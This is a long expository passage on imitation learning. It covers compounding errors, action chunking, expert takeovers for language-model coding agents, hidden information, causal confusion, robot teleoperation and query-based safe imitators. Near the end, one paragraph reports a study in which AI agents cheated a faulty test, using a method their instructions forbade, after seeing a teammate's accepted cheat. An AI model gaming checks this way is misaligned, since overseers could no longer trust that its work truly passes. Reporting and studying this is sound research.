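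Zhang and colleagues analyse two remedies that roboticists already use. The first is action chunking, in which the imitator chooses several actions at once and carries them out without responding to new observations. This helps because the trouble in these systems comes from the imitator's own reactions to small errors. If it stops reacting for a few steps, a stable system damps the errors by itself. With long enough chunks, the error in use is at most a constant multiple of the error on the recordings, however long the task. In a simulated task of hanging up a tool, slightly longer chunks raised the success rate sharply.

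Action chunking requires a system that is stable without feedback from the imitator, such as an arm that receives position commands. A truck that receives raw steering commands does not meet this requirement, because a sideways offset does not go away by itself. At 80 km/h, the truck would also travel 22 metres during a one-second chunk before the imitator could respond to new observations.

The second remedy suits vehicles better. While the demonstrator is in control, the equipment adds small random disturbances to their actions, and the program records what the demonstrator meant to do. Slight nudges to a driver's steering therefore produce many examples of small offsets and the right corrections. Zhang and colleagues prove that this prevents errors from growing exponentially, even in systems that are unstable by themselves, if the system is smooth and the demonstrator recovers from small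 disturbances. Some runs must be left undisturbed because the disturbed ones drift slightly from the normal path. Unlike DAgger, the method needs only one round of data collection and never puts a half-trained policy in control. In one simulated running task, it did about as well as methods that need many rounds. Disturbing the steering of a loaded truck in traffic would still require care.

The results fit together once their conditions are side by side:

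| Source | How the extra cost or error can grow with T | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Ross and Bagnell | In proportion to T² | Low rate of mismatched actions on the demonstrator's situations |
| Ross and colleagues | In proportion to T | Low error rate on the imitator's own situations; recoverable mistakes |
| Foster and colleagues | In proportion to T, or not at all if the cost of a run has a fixed ceiling | Exact match possible; one policy for every step |
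| Simchowitz and colleagues | Exponentially | Continuous actions; unknown system; recordings with too little variation; smooth, simple imitator if the system is stable |
| Zhang and colleagues | Not at all | Stable system; long enough chunks of actions |

### Language-model agents that repair software

Language models drift away from a demonstrator too, although their words and commands are discrete, which should spare them the worst of the problems with continuous actions. *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that look for a bug in a program, edit files, run tests and submit a repair, which can take up to 80 turns. The demonstrator was usually Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the imitators were smaller open models trained on its recorded work.

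To measure the drift, the researchers ran each model 50 times on each of 10 problems. After every turn, they converted the full history of the run into a list of 4,096 numbers that represents its content. They calculated a statistical distance between the imitator's histories and the demonstrator's. The distance dipped slightly until about turn 10, then rose sharply until turn 30 and more slowly after that. The distance between different samples of the demonstrator's own runs stayed very low.

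This is good evidence that the imitators end up in situations the demonstrator seldom meets, but weaker evidence that their mistakes compound. Each history contains all the earlier turns, so an early difference stays in the record even if it does no harm. A different but equally good way of finding the bug would also count as distance. The sample is also small, at ten problems.

Lauffer and colleagues then adapted DAgger. An imitator starts on a problem, and at a random point within the first 30 turns the demonstrator takes over and finishes the job, without being told that another model started it. In one run, the imitator spent 29 turns failing to find the bug before the demonstrator found and repaired it. The researchers kept only the runs whose repairs passed all the tests, and trained the imitator only on the demonstrator's turns.

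DAgger's demonstrator labels each step but doesn't act on the label, so nobody learns whether its advice would have worked. Here the demonstrator takes over and continues to the end, and the tests show whether the recovery succeeded. But the method loses DAgger's mathematical guarantee, because the imitator's actions no longer produce the situations that follow the takeover.

The researchers tested the models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The larger imitator, with 32 billion parameters, started at 31.2%:

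| Additional training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 full demonstrations | 36.0% |
| 961 takeovers and 961 full demonstrations | 39.0% |
| 961 takeovers and 2,000 full demonstrations | 40.0% |

Training on about 1,900 examples of the mixture worked better than training on 3,000 ordinary demonstrations. Compared with training on 2,000 ordinary demonstrations, it let the larger imitator solve 23 more of the 500 problems, a relative gain of 13%. The smaller imitator, with 7 billion parameters, had a relative gain of 14%. If the results of the two larger models were independent, a difference of 23 problems would arise by chance about one time in eight. The comparison is somewhat more reliable than that because both models were tested on the same problems, and the gain at both model sizes adds further support. All these models are far weaker than today's best, so the comparison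 between training methods is more informative than the scores.

Two further tests show how easily the gain disappears. When the researchers also trained the larger model on its own part of each run, it solved 31.8% of the problems, almost no better than before. When they left in successful runs full of repetition, such as reading files 20 times in a row, it solved 36.4%, which suggests that even successful runs can contain habits an imitator should not learn.

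### What a live leader corrects

A lead driver steers according to the first truck's position, not the second's. If the second truck copies the steering and drifts left at 0.039 metres a second, the driver's commands are right for the first truck but don't correct the second truck's drift. It drifts as far as it would if it were replaying a recording of the steering.

Even a lead driver who saw the drift on a screen could do little about it, because any correction at the wheel would also steer the first truck out of its lane. The operator of a mirroring robot can correct drift more easily because there is only one machine to steer. In Wu and colleagues' system, an operator who notices the robot veering to one side can correct it by stepping the other way.

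Otherwise the follower has to measure its own deviation, as the platoon controllers do with the gap. A learned follower must also have been trained on examples of what to do when its sensor shows an offset. The leader's driving provides few such examples. If a company retrained its follower every night on the leader's driving that day, it would keep collecting examples from the middle of the lane, which would help no more than the extra laps helped the kart.

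A safety driver in the second truck supplies much better examples. Each takeover starts in a situation that the follower's own driving led to and shows how a person recovers from it, much as the stronger model did for the software agents. But careful drivers take over early, as the Norwegian drivers did when they covered the brake before a bend, so their corrections would mostly teach the follower to recover from small errors. Examples of recovery from larger errors would have to come from a simulator or a test track.

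In a simpler design, the learned policy chooses where the truck should be over the next few seconds, and an engineered controller measures the truck's offset from that path and steers to correct it. A small error in the policy then moves the truck by a small amount, and slightly misaligned wheels no longer carry it out of its lane. The policy can still choose a bad path, particularly in situations that neither the leader nor a safety driver has shown it.

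## When the demonstrator sees, knows or can do something the follower cannot

A follower that copies perfectly can still do the wrong thing, because the demonstrator may have acted on information the follower lacks, or with a body that works differently. In the platoon trials, engineers could measure the differences in road and load that mattered. Missing information is harder to handle, because a recording usually contains no sign that anything is missing.

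### What a recording leaves out

Suppose a truck driver brakes 60 metres before a stop line on a dry road and 120 metres before it on ice. The driver can feel the ice, but the recordings of these stops contain only the truck's speed and distance from the line.

Let s be the state that the imitator observes, u the fact that only the demonstrator knows, and a the action. The demonstrator's policy is then π(a | s, u), the probability of each action given both s and u. Bo and Ghassami (2026), in *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift*, use a definition of this kind, and one of their examples of u is the grip between tyre and road. An imitator that never observes u can at best learn an average over its possible values:

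P(a | s) = sum over u of π(a | s, u) × P(u | s)

The fact u is hidden information if it changes the demonstrator's action while s stays the same.

If one day in ten is icy, an imitator that matches this average perfectly will brake at 120 metres at random, one time in ten. On an icy day it brakes too late nine times out of ten. Its braking distances have exactly the same frequencies as the driver's, so comparing those frequencies would not reveal the problem. Foster and colleagues' favourable result for behaviour cloning does not apply here, because no policy that uses only speed and distance can match the driver exactly.

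Hidden information can also make a harmful action look useful. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, gives the example of airline tickets. Prices and sales both rise in the holiday season, so a program that learns from sales records that don't mark the holidays may infer that raising prices sells more tickets. Fuel costs change ticket prices without changing how many people want to fly, so the program can use the price changes they cause to learn how a higher price really affects sales.

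### The two doors

When an imitator makes several decisions in a row, its own earlier actions can also mislead it. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) explain this in *Shaking the foundations* with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. Their reasoning is easiest to see with two doors instead of boxes and an added hint.

A building has two exits, one of which is locked. The locked exit is equally likely to be the left or the right. The demonstrator knows which exit is open and walks straight to it, ignoring a sign halfway along the route that points to the open exit 80% of the time and to the locked one otherwise.

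An imitator trained on recordings of these walks isn't told which door is open. The demonstrator went left in half the recordings, so the imitator picks a side at random. If it sets off to the left and the sign then points right, it should turn round, because the left door now has only a 20% chance of being open. But in every recording where the demonstrator went left and the sign pointed right, the sign was wrong and the demonstrator kept going. An imitator that predicts the demonstrator perfectly will therefore keep going too, and four times out of five it will reach a locked door.

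Bayes' rule shows where the mistake comes from. It gives each possibility a weight, which is its starting probability, times the probability that the demonstrator would then go left, times the probability that the sign would then point right:

left door open: 0.5 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.1

right door open: 0.5 × 0 × 0.8 = 0

The left door gets all the weight, so the imitator is certain of it. The factors 1 and 0 are correct for the demonstrator, who would never walk towards a locked door. But the imitator chose left at random, so its choice is no evidence about the doors. Ortega and colleagues' repair is to treat the imitator's own actions as interventions, written do(a) in the mathematics of causation. This removes the middle factor:

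left door open: 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

right door open: 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4

The probability of the left door is then 0.1 / 0.5, or 20%.

| Probability that the left door is open | Own choice counted as evidence | Own choice treated as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 50% |
| After setting off to the left | 100% | 50% |
| After the sign points right | 100% | 20% |

An imitator that always goes to the more likely door gets out on the first attempt 80% of the time with the repair and 50% of the time without it, the same as if there were no sign.

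More recordings would not help, because they would all show the demonstrator ignoring the sign. Ortega and colleagues propose instead that the imitator choose its own actions during training while a demonstrator who knows the answer shows at each step what they would have done. If the imitator set off to the left and saw the sign point right, the demonstrator would choose the right-hand door in 80% of such cases, and the imitator would learn the correct odds. DAgger also has a demonstrator label the situations the imitator gets into, but an imitator that could already predict the demonstrator exactly would gain little from it. When the demonstrator has hidden information, the imitator needs the labels however well it predicts. Ortega and colleagues regard solving the problem from recordings alone as an open question, since it requires assumptions about what the hidden fact might be.

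They also tested the repair on a slot machine with five arms. The best arm paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The demonstrator chose the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. If the imitator counts its own choice as evidence, choosing an arm multiplies the odds that it is the best one, compared with any other arm, by 6. If the arm then fails to pay out, those odds are divided by only 3, so they still end up twice as high as before the choice.

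In two of its three 20-round runs, the unrepaired imitator mostly played a wrong arm, in one of them 19 times out of 20. The repaired imitator chose the best arm in at least eight of the last ten rounds in all three of its runs. These six runs are only an illustration, but the algebra behind them applies generally.

A language model can make the same mistake with its own sentences. Ortega and colleagues imagine a customer who keeps telling a fast-food chatbot that the restaurant is serving tacos, while the chatbot keeps returning to its earlier statement that cheeseburgers are on the menu. They expect the mistake to do little harm when other observations, such as a completely reliable sign, reveal the hidden fact anyway.

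### Effects mistaken for causes

An imitator can also fail because it observes too much. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the classic example. Two cars learn to drive from the same recordings, one with a view of the road and the dashboard, the other with a view of the road alone. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the first car learns to brake when the light is on. It predicts the recorded driver's actions very well. But when it drives itself, the light stays off until it brakes, so nothing prompts it to start braking.

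An imitator can also go wrong by relying on the demonstrator's previous action. If a driver presses or releases the brake once every ten seconds and the imitator makes ten decisions a second, repeating the previous action matches the recordings 99% of the time, but an imitator that does only this never brakes. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, a 2020 paper, calls this the copycat problem.

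To test the effect, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the imitator's observations in two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. With this extra input, the imitators predicted the demonstrator's actions almost perfectly on recordings they had not trained on. But they needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as imitators without it, or never did. The researchers also cite a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. A policy that received the car's past positions predicted the recorded driving better than one that did not, but it covered only about half the distance, with nearly twice as many collisions. The number of collisions varied widely between runs, so the size of that difference is uncertain.

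As a remedy, De Haan and colleagues trained one network that could work with any subset of its inputs, then searched for the right subset by trial runs or by asking the demonstrator. In the simple control tasks, a few dozen trial runs were enough. Asking the demonstrator helped there too, but not in the Atari games. Trial runs with the wrong subset would be dangerous in a real truck. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) vary the situation in which each task starts, which helps to reveal which inputs the demonstrator does not respond to. Their method needs no trial runs scored by reward and no questions to the demonstrator. They applied it to two simple simulated control tasks.

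Another approach is to record what the demonstrator was looking at. Prabhakar, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Imitation Learning with Human Guidance*, trained a program on Atari games and the players' eye movements, giving more weight to the objects that players tend to look at. This should help against misleading objects on the screen, but it can't supply knowledge that the player got elsewhere.

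Gap controllers in platoons largely avoid causal confusion because an engineer decides which measurements are allowed to trigger the truck's brakes. A learned follower that could observe its own brake status would be at risk of this problem.

### When the measurement is unreliable

The obvious remedy for hidden information is to measure it. A truck could record how much its wheels slip to estimate roughly how much grip the road has. Bo and Ghassami study cases where such a measurement is noisy and either the measurement or the surroundings change after training. They compare two ordinary forms of behaviour cloning and find that both fail, for different reasons.

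The first form uses only the observed state. Drivers go slowly and brake early on ice, so low speed and early braking occur together in the recordings. An imitator given only speed and distance would learn to brake early whenever it moves slowly, even in a traffic jam on a dry road. The second form adds the measurement and the previous state. It predicts the demonstrator better during training, but may fail on a truck whose slip sensor is calibrated differently.

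Bo and Ghassami instead look for the action that the demonstrator would take most often if something outside the system set the state to s. This is the action a with the largest value of

sum over u of π(a | s, u) × P(u)

This average differs from the earlier one only in using P(u) instead of P(u | s). It weights each value of the hidden fact u by its overall frequency, whatever the speed, so the misleading link between low speed and ice disappears. The recordings do not contain u, but the method can estimate the sum from the noisy measurement and the previous state, provided both carry enough information about u.

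In simulations with 100 to 1,000 training examples, the first form of cloning got worse when the link between the state and the hidden fact changed, and the second got worse when the measurement changed. The new method's error stayed about the same in both cases.

The researchers then used hourly records of patients in intensive care. The imitator observed heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen level, breathing rate and temperature, while blood lactate was the hidden fact. The records do not contain the doctors' treatments, so a programmed rule chose one of three levels of support in the doctor's place. When the researchers tested the imitators on patients with longer stays and higher lactate, both forms of cloning made more errors. When the measurement of lactate also changed, the form that relied on that measurement became much worse. The new method had the lowest error and remained stable.

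This is good evidence that the method handles the kinds of change it was designed for, but weak evidence about medicine, since an error here means only a disagreement with a programmed rule. The goal itself is also a problem. If one day in ten is icy, the driver's most common action 120 metres from the line is not to brake, so the method would brake late every day. It avoids being misled by the measurement, but it also loses any information the measurement could have provided about today's road. An engineer might prefer to brake early every day, because that is safe on both surfaces. That choice depends on how bad a crash would be, which can't be determined from how often the driver takes each action.

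### What a live leader adds

A leader who is present can remove the problem, because the leader's next action reveals the missing information. If someone who knows the building walks ahead and turns left, the follower can conclude that the left door is open. This is the same calculation that misled the imitator, with the factors 1 and 0 restored, but this time the person who chose left knew which door was open.

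The follower can infer what the leader knows only if the leader acts on it before the follower must choose. A lead driver who knows that an exit five kilometres ahead is closed drives just like one who doesn't, until the exit comes up. The hidden fact must also apply to both of them. The follower can learn about ice on the road from the leader's braking, but not about a car that merges behind the leader. The follower also has to keep the leader's actions separate from its own, or it will again treat its own guesses as knowledge. This matters most just after it loses the leader, when the latest actions it can draw on are its own.

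*Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023) describes agents built at Google DeepMind that learned to use a leader in this way. Their simulated world has uneven ground, obstacles and several coloured spheres. An agent gains a point for each sphere it enters in the right order and loses a point for each one it enters out of order. Nobody tells the agent the order, which changes from task to task. With five spheres, a random guess at the order is right one time in twelve. The agent can watch an expert that knows the order walk the route.

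The agents learned by trial and error, with points as their only reward and programmed bots as experts. The bots disappeared and reappeared at random, so the agents benefited from remembering the route. An extra training task, predicting where the expert was, made the agents attend to it. Agents that lacked any one of this task, the expert or a memory scored nothing.

When the tasks stayed easy, an agent first learned to follow, then to remember the route, and finally to work out the order by experiment, without an expert. To keep it dependent on the expert, the researchers made the tasks harder as it improved. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), an earlier version of the work, proves that in a simple setting, an agent that can already observe everything relevant cannot learn to follow from reward alone. Such an agent gains nothing by following, because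 the leader has no information that it lacks.

The researchers measured how much an agent gained from the expert with this formula:

score = ½ × (full − solo) / E + ½ × (half − solo) / E

E is the expert's own score, and the other three terms are the agent's scores with the expert present throughout, absent throughout, and present for the first half only. An agent that ignores the expert gets about 0. One that follows perfectly but forgets the route once the expert leaves gets about 0.75, and one that also remembers it gets about 1. On flat ground with four spheres and a human demonstrator, the best agent reached 0.85. It could keep following the route for several times as long as the demonstration lasted.

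Each order earned the same reward in reverse, so the agent's direction was a good test of whether it was copying the expert. In 1,000 trials, every correct circuit the agent completed went in the direction the expert had shown.

The evidence from human demonstrators is more limited. In the tests, the agent followed recordings of one member of the research team. That person could not react to the agent, and one player cannot represent people in general. The researchers also don't know whether the agent remembered the order of the spheres or just the path over the ground.

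### Robots with a different body

The agent in that world had the same kind of simulated body as its expert. A humanoid robot often has shorter arms and legs than the operator it mirrors, so the same movement can have a different result. *HuMiT* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this. At the start of each session, the operator stands in a fixed pose, and the software compares the lengths of the person's limbs with the robot's. From then on, it multiplies the position of each hand and foot by the resulting ratio.

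If the operator's arm is 70 centimetres long and the robot's is 45, a robot that copies the operator's posture moves its hand only 0.64 times as far. When the operator reaches 50 centimetres forward for a cup, the robot's hand moves 32 centimetres and stops 18 short of a cup at the same distance. An operator who can see the robot's hand will reach further to correct for this, but the robot cannot reach a cup 60 centimetres away unless it leans or steps forward.

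Scaling can also cause the robot and the operator to move apart as they walk. *ExtremControl* (2026) describes a system that scales the positions of the hips and feet by the ratio of hip heights. If the robot's hips are four-fifths as high as the operator's, it covers 80 centimetres for every metre the operator walks. Cao and colleagues' robot receives the operator's walking speed but not a position in the room, so it can drift, as robots that copy only joint angles do. If it walked 2 centimetres a second too fast, it would be 1.2 metres too far forward after a minute.

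A robot also moves later than its operator. Cao and colleagues used video of the two together to measure a median delay of 65 milliseconds over 16 movements, compared with 120 to 245 milliseconds for other systems in the same test. The *ExtremControl* system had a delay of 54 milliseconds with wired motion capture and 64 with a wireless headset. Wu and colleagues measured delays of roughly 50 to 150 milliseconds along four paths through their system. *MIRROR* (2026) reports a delay of 170 to 250 milliseconds for a robot that copies an operator filmed by a camera.

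Delays can be compared only roughly between papers. *ExtremControl* estimates the delays of earlier systems from their published videos. For two of these systems, it estimates 427 and 234 milliseconds, while Cao and colleagues measured 245 and 120. Still, the newest systems are clearly faster than most of the earlier ones, whose delays *ExtremControl* estimates at 178 to more than 700 milliseconds.

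If an operator's hand moves at one metre a second, a delay of 200 milliseconds leaves the robot's hand 20 centimetres behind. The operator sees where the robot was and corrects a position it has already left. In simulated reaching tasks, *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026) found that delay made operators overshoot the target, wait and then reverse. Reducing the delay below about 100 milliseconds brought little further improvement. Faster tasks may need a shorter delay. The *ExtremControl* robot, with a delay of 54 milliseconds, could return, balance and juggle a ping-pong ball, tasks that the researchers say earlier systems were too slow for.

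Slower work can also go badly. *Towards Miniature Humanoid Tele-Loco-Manipulation Using Virtual Reality and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a small humanoid that lagged its operator by about 220 milliseconds and moved 2 of 6 blocks to the right place in ten minutes. The delay was probably not the only cause of this poor result.

A robot can hide some of the delay by predicting what the operator will do next. In tests of *GAE* (2026), a robot without prediction was still copying an earlier pose after the operator had moved to another, and prediction brought the robot's pose closer to the operator's. But if the operator suddenly stops because a child has run in front of the robot, the robot may briefly continue the predicted movement.

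A mismatch that makes the robot fall is the hardest for the operator to correct. A person leaning on a table can hold a posture that would topple a robot with no table beside it, and the operator can't feel the robot begin to tip. Cao and colleagues removed physically impossible movements from their training data. That makes sense for learning to track, but the robot got no practice in training with an operator who asks for something its body cannot do. A short delay between the operator's movement and the robot's doesn't show that the robot would stay upright in that situation.

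### Copying a bad example

Everything so far has assumed that the demonstrator is right, but Bhoopchand and colleagues also tested their agent with experts that made mistakes. The agent coped well with random mistakes, although it had met none in training. According to the 2022 version of the paper, it could still remember the correct route until random movements made up more than 30% of the expert's behaviour, and could succeed by following the expert even when they made up 50%.

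By contrast, the agent copied the bot's consistent mistakes in two runs. In one, the bot switched from a correct route to a wrong one, and the agent kept following. In the other, the bot showed a wrong route from the start and then disappeared, and the agent kept repeating that route alone. The agent lost a point for each wrong sphere and could observe its own score, so it had the information it needed to stop. These runs were chosen as illustrations and do not show how often this happens.

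The researchers attribute this to the agent's training, in which it met only near-perfect experts and following them always helped. They suggest training with a variety of experts, including unreliable ones and some with different goals, so that an agent learns whom to follow and when to explore for itself.

The two doors show what such an agent would need to learn. Suppose that the leader picks the open door only 70% of the time. The leader goes left and the sign points right. The factors 1 and 0 become 0.7 and 0.3:

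left door open: 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.07

right door open: 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.12

There is now a 37% chance that the left door is open, so the follower should ignore the leader and go right. If the leader is right 90% of the time, the chance is 69% and the follower should go left. A follower that has only seen perfect leaders has had no chance to learn to distinguish these cases. A mirroring robot doesn't compare the probabilities at all, and repeats the operator's slip about a tenth of a second later.

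AI agents that work in teams can pick up bad behaviour from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by a method their instructions forbade. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. When a shared record showed agents that a teammate had cheated and the system had accepted the work, 94% of them cheated, but only 4% did when they saw only honest work.

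Both the example and its acceptance seem to have influenced the agents. When a line in the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. Most agents still copied, perhaps because the cheat showed them a method that worked. The choice of model also made a large difference. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw a cheat accepted.

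In Vaid's experiments, the agents read a record of another AI agent's finished work rather than following a person live. The results are strong evidence that many current models copy an accepted violation from a teammate, but weak evidence of what they would do if a human leader broke the rules in front of them.

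## Asking the demonstrator when unsure, and what can be proved

In many of the failures described so far, a follower acted when it could not predict what its demonstrator would do. Cohen and colleagues designed an imitator that tends to ask the demonstrator to choose in such cases. It could be used, for example, to answer a sales representative's emails. They proved limits on how often it has to ask and on how much more likely a disaster becomes when it replaces the demonstrator.

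### Acting on the lowest estimate

The imitator starts with a list of models of the demonstrator. Each model is a policy with a starting weight, which is the probability that it is the demonstrator's real policy before the imitator has seen any actions. At every step the imitator does the following:

1. If the demonstrator chose the last action, it multiplies each model's weight by the probability that the model gave to that choice. It then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.
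2. It ranks the models by weight. It keeps a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it, where α is a small number that the programmer chooses.
3. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of the kept models assigns to it.
4. It draws an action with these probabilities. They usually add up to less than 1, and the rest is the probability of a query.

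Suppose that a client wants a discount and the imitator has kept two models of the representative. One gives a probability of 0.9 to agreeing and 0.1 to refusing, and the other gives 0.6 and 0.4. The imitator agrees with probability 0.6, refuses with probability 0.1, and makes a query with probability

1 − (0.6 + 0.1) = 0.3

Each answer shifts the models' weights. If both models start with equal weights, α is 0.001, and the second model is right, the imitator needs roughly 22 answers to drop the first model, which takes about 75 steps. It then has one model left and stops asking.

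Because the imitator uses the lowest estimate, it never takes an action by itself with a higher probability than the demonstrator would, as long as one of the kept models is right. The demonstrator's choices during queries add a little to an action's total probability. If the first model is right, a refusal has a total probability of 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.13, where the representative alone would refuse with probability 0.1. In general, if θ is the probability of a query, no action becomes more than 1 + θ times as likely as under the demonstrator, so an action that the demonstrator would never take stays impossible.

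The imitator learns only from the demonstrator's choices, so it also avoids the mistake at the two doors, where a program treated its own guess as evidence. If one kept model predicts with certainty that the demonstrator will go left and another that they will go right, the lowest probability of each action across the kept models is zero, so the imitator always asks the demonstrator.

### Limits on queries and on disasters

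Let θ₁, θ₂ and so on be the query probabilities at successive steps, A the number of available actions, and w the starting weight of the true model. The limit on querying is

expected value of (θ₁³ + θ₂³ + θ₃³ + …) ≤ A × (24/w + 12) / α³

The sum runs over infinitely many steps, so it can stay below a fixed number only if queries become rare, though they need not stop. If the query probability at step t were 1/√t, the cubes would never add up to more than about 2.6, but the imitator would still make about 2,000 queries in the first million steps.

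The true model has to stay among the kept ones. The probability that it does so at every step is at least 1 − α/w, so α should be far smaller than w.

The main theorem concerns bad events, such as losing a client. Let p be the probability that the event happens within t steps if the demonstrator acts throughout, let s be the right-hand side of the limit on querying, and let x = t²s/(27p). The probability that the event happens with the imitator in place, and with the true model always among the kept ones, is at most

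t²s / (ln x − 3 ln ln(1 + x^(1/3)))³

As p gets smaller, x grows and the expression shrinks towards zero, so an event that is unlikely enough under the demonstrator is also unlikely under the imitator. The theorem holds because each step can multiply the probability of a course of events by at most 1 + θ, and θ is usually close to zero once queries are rare.

The results on behaviour cloning and DAgger assume that the task restarts many times, like the kart that goes back to the middle of the track. Cohen and colleagues' theorems need no restarts, so they also cover a driver who has only one car. They also don't assume any limit on how bad an event can be.

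### A travel agency with fussy clients

Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator in a simulated travel agency. The demonstrator is an employee who chooses restaurants for three clients by answering four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the place should have a Michelin star. Because clients like variety, she answers partly at random, saying yes with a probability of one third, two thirds or 1, depending on the client and the question. Three clients and four questions give 12 probabilities, each with three possible values, so there are 3¹² = 531,441 possible models of her. A client leaves once the recommendations clearly don't fit, which takes only one restaurant without a Michelin star if the client always wants one.

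In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator averaged about 487 queries per run, and no client left. It queried on 1.5% of all steps, but clients needed a restaurant on only three steps in eight, so it asked about roughly 4% of the recommendations.

One run shows how cautious the rule is. At step 1,000, the kept models assigned probabilities from 0.11 to 0.44 to one combination of answers for the second client, and the imitator used the lowest, 0.11.

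The real employee was one of the 531,441 models, so the experiment could not show what happens when she is not among them. It showed that the imitator can ask far less often than the theorem allows. For this agency, the theorem limits the sum of cubed query probabilities to about 2 × 10⁵⁰, but over 32,768 steps that sum could not exceed 32,768 even if the imitator asked every time.

### How much the guarantees are worth

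The limits are also loose in simpler cases. With two actions, a starting weight of 0.01 for the true model and α = 0.001, the limit on querying is

2 × (24/0.01 + 12) / 0.001³ ≈ 4.8 × 10¹²

or about 5 trillion. An imitator that made ten decisions a second could ask about every one of them for 15,000 years without exceeding it. With these values there is also a chance of up to 10% that the true model drops out at some point. Reducing α to 0.0001 would cut that to 1%, but would make the limit on querying a thousand times higher.

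The theorem about bad events is no tighter. With the same values and just 1,000 steps, it gives a useful bound only for events whose probability under the demonstrator has hundreds of thousands of zeros after the decimal point, so it gives none for a one-in-a-billion accident.

Cohen and colleagues call this a weakness and don't know whether better limits exist. They suggest letting the demonstrator act alone for a while at first, which would usually raise the weight of the true model. If that weight rose to 0.5 and α were 0.01, the limit on querying would fall to 120 million. For now, the theorems give reason to expect the design to work, but an engineer could not use them to certify a particular machine.

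They also require the true demonstrator to be on the list, which Cohen and colleagues concede is often unrealistic. Suppose the sales representative agrees to 30% of discounts, but the list contains only models that predict 90% and 60%. The representative's answers fit the 60% model better, so the imitator soon drops the other one. It then gives discounts twice as often as the representative would, and never asks again. A longer list is more likely to contain the right model, and in theory the list could include every program that runs within a certain time. No computer could check them all, so a practical version would have to use a small selection.

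The theorem on bad events also requires that an action have the same effect whoever chooses it. Hidden information breaks this condition. Suppose that one of two doors, chosen at random, is open each day, and the demonstrator always knows which. When the demonstrator goes left, the left door is always open, but when the imitator goes left, it is open only half the time. After enough days, the model that fits best is one in which the demonstrator goes left half the time. The imitator then keeps only that model and picks a door at random without asking. A query reveals a hidden fact that stays the same, but the imitator can mistake one that changes every day for chance.

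The theory also assumes that the demonstrator answers from the imitator's situation. The sales representative reads the same email that the imitator would have answered. The lead driver of a platoon can answer only for the first truck, so a safety driver in the second would have to answer instead. Even then, the theory assumes that nothing changes before the answer arrives, but a truck at 80 km/h travels 44 metres during a two-second wait.

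### Asking in unfamiliar situations

An imitator can also ask the demonstrator when a situation is unlike any it knows, even if its models agree. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) study such a program in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. They call the demonstrator a mentor, and one of their examples is a doctor who oversees surgical robots.

Plaut and colleagues start from a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". A program has two possible actions, one leading to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. A program that learns by trial and error cannot discover which is which without risking the bad one. Most theories of learning avoid this problem by assuming that the program can recover from any mistake. Plaut and colleagues instead let the program ask a mentor.

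Their main assumption is called local generalization. It means that what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. If s and s′ are two situations, the assumption is

|safety in s of the mentor's action for s − safety in s of the mentor's action for s′| ≤ L × distance between s and s′

Safety here is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe at that step, and L is a fixed number. If the mentor brakes gently at a gap of 20 metres, braking gently at 20.5 metres should be nearly as safe. Whether the assumption holds depends on how the program describes situations. A 3-millimetre spot on an X-ray usually carries about the same risk as one of 3.1 millimetres. If the risk jumped at 3 millimetres, the two spots would need very different descriptions for the assumption to hold.

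At each step, an ordinary learning algorithm suggests an action. The program then looks for the most similar earlier situation in which the mentor chose that action, counting only situations where it asked because they were unfamiliar. If the distance to that situation is greater than a threshold ε, the program asks the mentor and does what the mentor says. Otherwise it follows the suggestion. It also occasionally asks at random so that the learning algorithm can improve.

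A wrong suggestion that passes this test adds at most L × ε to the risk, because the mentor chose the same action in a situation no further away than ε. If the algorithm makes R wrong suggestions, then

added risk of catastrophe ≤ L × ε × R

With L = 0.001 per metre, ε = 0.5 metres and 20 wrong suggestions, that is 1%. A smaller ε lowers the risk but leads to more queries.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, had already shown that a program could avoid catastrophe in this way with a limited number of queries. The newer result also covers how well the program does its job. Over T steps, both the number of queries and the reward it loses compared with the mentor grow roughly in proportion to

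T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

where n is the number of quantities that describe a situation. The exponent is below 1, so in a long enough run the program asks about a vanishing share of its decisions and does almost as well as the mentor on average. According to Plaut and colleagues, this may be the first proof that a program can do both in an unknown world where some mistakes are permanent.

For anything complicated, "long enough" is extremely long. Leaving out constant factors, the formula gives these figures:

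| Quantities describing a situation | Share of steps with a query, in a run of a million steps | Length of run needed to reduce the share to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁸ steps |
| 2 | 10% | 10¹² steps |
| 4 | 25% | 10²⁰ steps |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ steps |

Even a follower that observed only its gap, its speed, the leader's speed and the slope of the road would have four quantities, and a camera image has thousands. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm "is not ready for practical usage". They expect starting with a set of recordings would help a lot, because the program would not have to learn everything from queries.

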